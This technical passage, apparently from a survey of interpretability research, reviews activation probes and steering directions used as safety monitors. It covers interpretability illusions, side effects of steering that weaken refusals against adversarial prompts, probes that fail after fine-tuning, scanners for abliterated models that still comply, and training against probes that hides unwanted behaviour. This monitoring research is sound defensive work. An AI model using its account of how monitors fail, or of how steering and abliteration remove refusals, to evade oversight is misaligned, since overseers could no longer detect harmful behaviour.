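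Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences about two people, such as Mary and John, in which John hands something over and the model has to name the recipient, Mary. To try to make the model answer "John", they swapped its activations along a direction with those from a sentence in which the names appear in the opposite order. They found each direction by distributed alignment search (DAS), which optimises a direction until swapping along it has the desired effect. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

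| What they swapped, layer 8 | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the output matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping the whole MLP activation doesn't reduce the preference, but swapping one direction within it removes almost half. About 70% of that effect disappears when Makelov and colleagues remove the part of the direction that the output matrix maps to zero, as they expected for an illusion. They support the residual-stream direction with further experiments on the mechanism, and they consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

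In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They repeated the experiment and got similar results: intervening on the residual stream changed 70% of answers, and intervening on the MLP changed 4%. But they interpret 4% as a failure to find anything, so in their view there is no false discovery to explain. They also object to measuring how much of the model's preference for the right name is removed. If the probability of that name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half the preference is gone, yet the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure because several components usually contribute to one answer, and three components with an effect of this size would together change it. Both arguments are reasonable, so it makes sense to report both numbers, as Makelov and colleagues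 did.

The more technical objection concerns the test itself. Makelov and colleagues illustrate the illusion with a small network whose hidden state is (x, 0, x) and whose output is 2h₂ + h₃. They treat the third coordinate as the one that really carries x. Wu and colleagues split this direction as the test requires and find that most of the effect disappears:

```
(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)
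the first part doesn't affect the output, the second does

swap from an input of 5 into an input of 1:
along (0, 0, 1):                      output 5
along the second part, length 0.45:   output 1.8
along the second part, length one:    output 5
```

With an output of 1.8, only 20% of the change from 1 to 5 remains, so the test would reject a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. But this result comes from leaving the second part at its shortened length, while the formula for swapping along a direction requires a length of one. Rescaling the second part to that length preserves the whole effect. The same is true for the illusory direction (1, 1, 0), because this network has a single output and every direction that affects it has the same second part apart from its length. The small network therefore can't show that the test works. GPT-2 doesn't have this problem, because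 its MLP has 768 outputs.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues optimised a direction for a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction with thousands of adjustable numbers can easily fit one pair, so Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

For a safety map, the risk depends on where the directions come from. A dormant coordinate has the same average in both classes, so it contributes nothing to a difference in means apart from sampling noise. Directions that researchers optimise for their effect on behaviour, such as those in refusal cones, can contain one. For these, it is sensible to swap held-out pairs, compare the result with swapping the whole activation, and check whether the new activation resembles real ones. In the two-coordinate example, this last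 check would reveal the problem, because no real input has a second coordinate of 1.

### Specificity and side effects

A large enough change to the activations will disrupt almost any behaviour, so an intervention should be compared with random ones of the same size. Directions from shuffled labels are again a fairer control than fully random ones, which in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016 with any given direction. The controls should have the same length as the real direction for steering, and should change the activations by the same average amount for ablation. The probability that the real direction has a larger effect than all of 19 such controls by chance is 1 in 20.

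Passing this test doesn't mean that the direction affects only the property it is named after. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and looked for matching sparse autoencoder features in two small models. Most features were predictive of only one concept, which would usually count as good separation. They then steered with the best feature for each concept and measured the effects on all the others:

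```
selectivity = change in the target concept / sum of changes in the other concepts
```

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and autoencoder. The sum covers seven to nine other labels, so a selectivity of 0.25 means that each of them changed roughly half as much as the target. The features did not interact, however. Steering with two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.98). This is compatible with poor selectivity:

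```
                     tense   sentiment
feature for tense:     +2       +1
feature for sentiment:  0       +3
both together:         +2       +4
```

The effects add up perfectly, but the tense feature still changes sentiment. Mueller and colleagues measured these changes with probes on the last layer, not in generated text, so some of the side effects could come from the probes. In the selectivity test, they also set each feature to five times its highest normal value, and a weaker intervention might be more selective. Such a table is still a good check for a safety map. It shows how steering with each direction affects every named property, along with length and fluency.

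The properties most likely to change are those closest to the target. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) distinguish three kinds of specificity: whether steering preserves general abilities, whether it preserves closely related behaviour, and whether that related behaviour holds up under unusual or adversarial inputs. They reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Only two covered closely related behaviour, and none covered it under adversarial inputs.

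Four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters were steered to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. The models mostly kept their general abilities and fluency, and they still refused most openly harmful requests. But all four became more vulnerable to adversarial prompts, even with steering methods designed to preserve refusals of harmful requests. A specificity test that used only ordinary harmful prompts would have missed this vulnerability.

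Goyal and Daumé suggest that adversarial prompts make the model represent harmful requests as harmless, so steering it towards answering harmless requests also affects disguised harmful ones. Their evidence is a plot of the first two principal components at one layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, where the disguised requests lie close to harmless ones. The two kinds of request could still differ in directions with less variance, which the plot doesn't show.

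Steering can also weaken safety when its target has no obvious connection to refusal. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found this in three models with directions for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. They trained a single direction to capture the harmful side effect and removed that direction from each steering vector. This restored safety to near or above its original level and kept 88% to 113% of the intended effect on average, depending on the model. Removing the ordinary refusal direction helped much less. A steering vector can therefore be perpendicular to the known refusal direction and still interfere with refusal, so side effects have to be measured in the model's behaviour rather than ruled out from cosines.

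## Rechecking the map when the model changes

Developers fine-tune models, compress them and replace them with new releases, often while keeping the old monitor. The earlier tests show how the map performs only on the weights it was fitted to, so developers need to rerun the tests when the weights change.

### Shifted, rotated or merged

Further training can do three different things to a map. Take the two-coordinate example again, with w = (2, 0.5) and b = −10.5, and let the new model change the activations in one of these ways:

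| Change to the activations | AUROC, old map | Harmless prompts above zero | AUROC after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 13% | 0.94 |
| Shift: everything moves by (1, 0) | 0.94 | 41% | 0.94 |
| Rotation: a quarter turn, (x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁) | 0.30 | 2% | 0.94 |
| Merger: both averages move to (5, 1) | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |

After the shift, changing the offset b to −12.5 restores the old scores exactly. After the rotation, no offset can help, but the new weights (−0.5, 2) work as well as the old ones did. After the merger, no weights or offset can work because the activations no longer contain the information the map read.

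A small labelled set is enough to tell these cases apart. With 100 examples per class, an AUROC of 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.02. You run the examples through the new model, score them with the old map, and refit the map by cross-validation on the same examples. A poor refit may only mean that 200 examples are too few, so you compare it with a refit on the same number of examples from the old model. Labels for a prompt's harmfulness stay valid when the model changes, but labels for refusal or deception don't, because they describe replies that the new model may no longer give.

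### Updates that mostly move the threshold

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes for harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a public successor and kept the probes and thresholds. The worst case was the change from Mistral 7B to its instruction-tuned version, where the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. AUROC changed by no more than this in any of their 18 main comparisons, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten.

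In one comparison, the error went the other way. Between two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, false alarms fell by about 95%, but the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. This failure is more dangerous because a monitor that flags too few prompts is easy to mistake for one that works well.

A change in the offset doesn't explain all of this, because the spread of the scores changed too. With normally distributed scores, modest changes in both add up quickly:

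```
threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average: 1% flagged
average rises by 0.5 standard deviations:  1.83             → 3.4%
spread grows by 20%:                       2.33/1.2 = 1.94  → 2.6%
both:                                      1.83/1.2 = 1.52  → 6.4%
```

Shire and Kim used this calculation as a check, measuring the average and spread on stored harmless prompts. Across many layers, it flagged 92% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the others. A rule based on AUROC flagged 2% of the same cases. To correct the false-alarm rate, they rescored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the new model and reset the threshold so that 1% scored above it. This brought the average rate back to within 4% of its target in the first nine comparisons.

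### Updates that turn the directions

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found much larger losses of AUROC. Duan froze probes for four properties in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B and tested them after two kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning with small added matrices (LoRA and its variants) did so in 43–54%. Across all updates, drops of this size were most common for private-information probes, at 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmfulness and 8% for the probe that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones.

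Retraining the probe on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in 42 cases that Duan checked, so the information was mostly still there. Probes could also be repaired without labels by running the same prompts through both models, fitting a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it by the study's lenient criterion, which required regaining only half the lost AUROC. The harmfulness and privacy probes returned almost exactly to their original AUROC.

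The threshold still needs to be reset after this realignment. When Shire and Kim tried realignment with ridge regression, the false-alarm rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, probably because ridge regression pulls predictions towards the average, which narrows the spread of the scores. With a map restricted to rotations and reflections, the rate was off by that much in 13 of the 27.

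Oddly, small LoRA updates did more damage in one study than full instruction tuning did in the other, probably because the studies applied their probes to different tokens. Duan used the last token of the formatted prompt, where the model is about to answer, while Shire and Kim averaged over the prompt's tokens and chose the best layer. *Represented but misread* supports this explanation. When its probes for distinguishing human from AI authorship were applied to the text itself, transferring them between base and post-trained models reduced separation by at most 0.15 standard deviations on average. That would lower an AUROC of 0.92 to about 0.90. The probes transferred less well at the position where the answer forms.

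A large rotation also doesn't have to hurt a probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on another model's written reasoning. The difference in means between unsafe and safe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, yet AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. The difference in means can turn without changing the gap between the groups' average scores:

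```
old difference in means: (2, 2),   w·(2, 2) = 5
new difference in means: (1.5, 4), w·(1.5, 4) = 5
angle between them: 24°
```

If the spread within the groups doesn't change, AUROC doesn't change either, so the angle between the old and new directions is a poor substitute for testing the old map. In this study, however, the probe's default threshold worked less well on the reasoning models, where it flagged 38–68% of alarming but harmless prompts, compared with 29–42% on the base models.

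### Harmfulness directions during training

In an exploratory forum report, Maruyama and Pace tracked harmfulness directions through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from initialisation to the final chat model. At each checkpoint, they computed a difference-in-means direction at layer 15 for each of seven kinds of harm. The directions fell into three groups, covering early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and post-training. Cosine similarity was high within each group and lower between groups. Some of the boundaries may look sharper than they are because the checkpoints are unevenly spaced. The average activations for harmful and harmless prompts also moved in nearly the same way, so much of the change seems to affect the whole activation space rather than harm in particular.

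Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but much less well after post-training. Those from about step 80,000 onwards worked on all later checkpoints, including the chat model. A lasting representation of harm may form around that step, but part of what carried over may be vocabulary. The test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and on them the AUROC was already about 0.9 near initialisation, when the model had learned almost nothing. On reworded test prompts, early checkpoints reached only 0.6 to 0.8.

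Steering gives somewhat better evidence. Maruyama and Pace added directions from six checkpoints to the final chat model. The earliest directions produced incoherent text or had no reliable effect on refusal. Those from about step 100,000 onwards changed refusal modestly in the expected way, and those from post-training changed it strongly. A direction from an old checkpoint can therefore still classify well when it steers the final model only weakly.

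### Do the classes ever merge?

The most dramatic report of a merger concerns guard models, which are language models trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 harmless instructions:

| Model | Refusals of 20 harmful prompts | Class separation (gap relative to spread) |
|---|---|---|
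| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85% → 0% | 0.68 → 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% → 15% | 0.62 → 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 35% → 5% | 0.97 → 1.01 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that Granite Guardian concentrates safety in a few directions, which fine-tuning then destroys. A broken model or measurement would explain their results at least as well as a loss specific to safety. The distance between the class averages, the cosine with the original activations and the similarity to the original geometry were all 0.00, as they would be if every activation at that layer were zero or the code had recorded it as zero. The model also neither refused nor complied in any of its 20 replies.

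WildGuard is the more useful case. The share of attacks that succeeded against it rose from 9.2% to 17.1% on four larger benchmarks, but the two classes stayed as far apart as before relative to their spread. A probe could therefore have kept working while the model's own classifications got worse.

Google's scanner for open-weight models relies on the idea that removing safety training merges a model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts. According to Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026), the tool runs pairs of these prompts through a model, takes activations 35–40% of the way through the layers, computes a direction, and measures the separation between the two classes in units called σ. An optional second check compares the direction with one from a trusted copy. The first paper, *AMS* (2026), reported 4–8σ for safe models and less than 2σ for models with removed or degraded safety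 training.

The later version, *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), is much more cautious. It covers 14 model configurations. When the threshold came from 13 of them and was tested on the one left out, the scanner was right 10 times, or 71%. With so few models, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 42% to 92%. The confidence intervals for σ had a median width of 3.4, almost as large as the gap the tool is meant to detect. The paper sorts modifications into four types ("abliteration" means editing the weights to remove a refusal direction):

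| What happened | Example | Separation | Cosine with original direction | Detected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes moved together | Base models, Dolphin | 0.5–1.4σ | – | Separation |
| Together and rotated | Abliterated Llama 3.1 | 3.33σ | 0.30 | Separation |
| Rotated only | Abliterated Gemma 2 9B | 4.54σ | 0.84 | Direction |
| Neither | DarkIdol 1.2 | 5.45σ | Preserved | Nothing |

DarkIdol complied with 97% of harmful requests. Like WildGuard, it shows that a model's activations can still separate harmful from harmless requests after the model stops acting on the difference, so checking activations can't replace testing behaviour.

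The first row is also less clear than it looks. The scanner measured a separation of only 0.69σ in a base Llama model, which Google takes as confirmation that safety structure is absent. But Tsatsos used probes to separate unsafe from safe prompts in four base models, including Llama 3.1 8B, with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93. The probes were applied to layers chosen for each model, mostly deeper than the scanner's. A low separation at one fixed depth may mean that the classes are easier to distinguish at another, so it is worth trying other layers before concluding that they have merged.

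Old and new models should still be compared at the same layer, because directions also rotate between layers within a single model. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) found an average cosine of only 0.285 between a concept's direction at the start and at the end of the layers where the concept takes shape. Comparing layer 15 of one version with layer 20 of the next could therefore show a rotation that training did not cause.

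### Probes written as sums of examples

Leask and Al Moubayed write a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations and report that the result performs about as well as the original probe. It also survives any affine change of the representation. To see why, let the new model's activations be h′ = Mh + t, with M an invertible matrix, and let the weights c₁ to c₁₀ add up to zero:

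```
d  = c₁h₁ + … + c₁₀h₁₀
d′ = c₁h₁′ + … + c₁₀h₁₀′ = Md
```

The shift t cancels, and M transforms the direction just as it transforms the activations. In the toy example, "harmful average minus harmless average" gives (2, 2) before the quarter turn and (−2, 2) after it, which is the same vector turned by 90°. You therefore keep the list of texts and their weights, and recompute the direction from the new model's activations. To keep the scores the same too, you also have to recompute the covariance C, because any invertible M leaves d·C⁻¹(h − h̄) unchanged but can change the plain product d·h.

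If a frozen probe fails on the new model but recomputing it with the same procedure works, the new model still arranges the examples the same way and only the coordinates have changed. Leask and Al Moubayed find that this partly explains some transfer failures between base and fine-tuned models, and that the representation changes less than other methods suggest. This agrees with Duan's repairs, which also needed only a linear map. Any confound in the ten examples also remains after the change.

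Theory gives limited support for expecting activations to change affinely when the model changes. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that if two models give identical outputs, their final-layer activations are related by an invertible affine map, provided that the activations and output weights use every dimension. An approximate version covers models with similar outputs. But safety maps usually take middle-layer activations as input, which the theorem doesn't cover, and fine-tuning is meant to change the outputs.

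### Carrying a map to another model

The same idea can connect two different models, even if their activations have different lengths. You run the same texts through both and fit an affine map from the new model's activations to the old one's. Combining it with the old probe gives an ordinary affine map for the new model:

```
h_old ≈ A h_new + c
w·(A h_new + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h_new + (w·c + b)
```

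*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) mapped activations between models in the same family. Probes trained on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters worked on activations mapped from one with 160 million, and directions that change the language of a reply transferred between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Lee and Kondor transferred safety monitors across families, from Qwen 7B to Mistral 7B, without labels for the second model. They align only the directions that a set of probes can read, which reveals when that set doesn't cover the property of interest.

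A map can be transferred to a new model, but there is little evidence yet that this works for properties as subtle as deception. As with reconstruction, a small overall error can also hide the loss of a low-variance direction such as refusal. If a few hundred labelled examples are available, refitting is usually safer. Transfer makes most sense when labels are expensive or the original examples can't be shared, and a transferred map needs the same held-out tests as any other.

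### When to reset, refit or discard

Before deployment, it helps to store at least 1,000 harmless prompts with their scores, a labelled set not used in fitting, and the AUROC on that set for both the old map and a small refit. These measurements need repeating after any change to the weights, at the same layer and in the format the monitor will use. The cut-offs below follow Duan and Shire and Kim and are conventions, so a high-stakes monitor may need stricter ones.

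| Old map's AUROC | Refitted AUROC | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.05 of before | – | Keep W. Reset the threshold if the false-alarm rate has doubled or halved |
| Down by more than 0.05 | Close to the old model's refit | Refit W and b, or realign the activations, then reset the threshold |
| Down by more than 0.05 | Clearly below the old model's refit | Try more data, other layers and a nonlinear probe. If only these work, build a new monitor from them; if nothing works, discard the map |

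*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that training a model against its own monitor can lower a frozen probe's score while the unwanted behaviour persists. In that case, the labels have to come from the model's behaviour, not the old scores. A refitted W is a new map, so its stability and its effect on the model have to be measured again.
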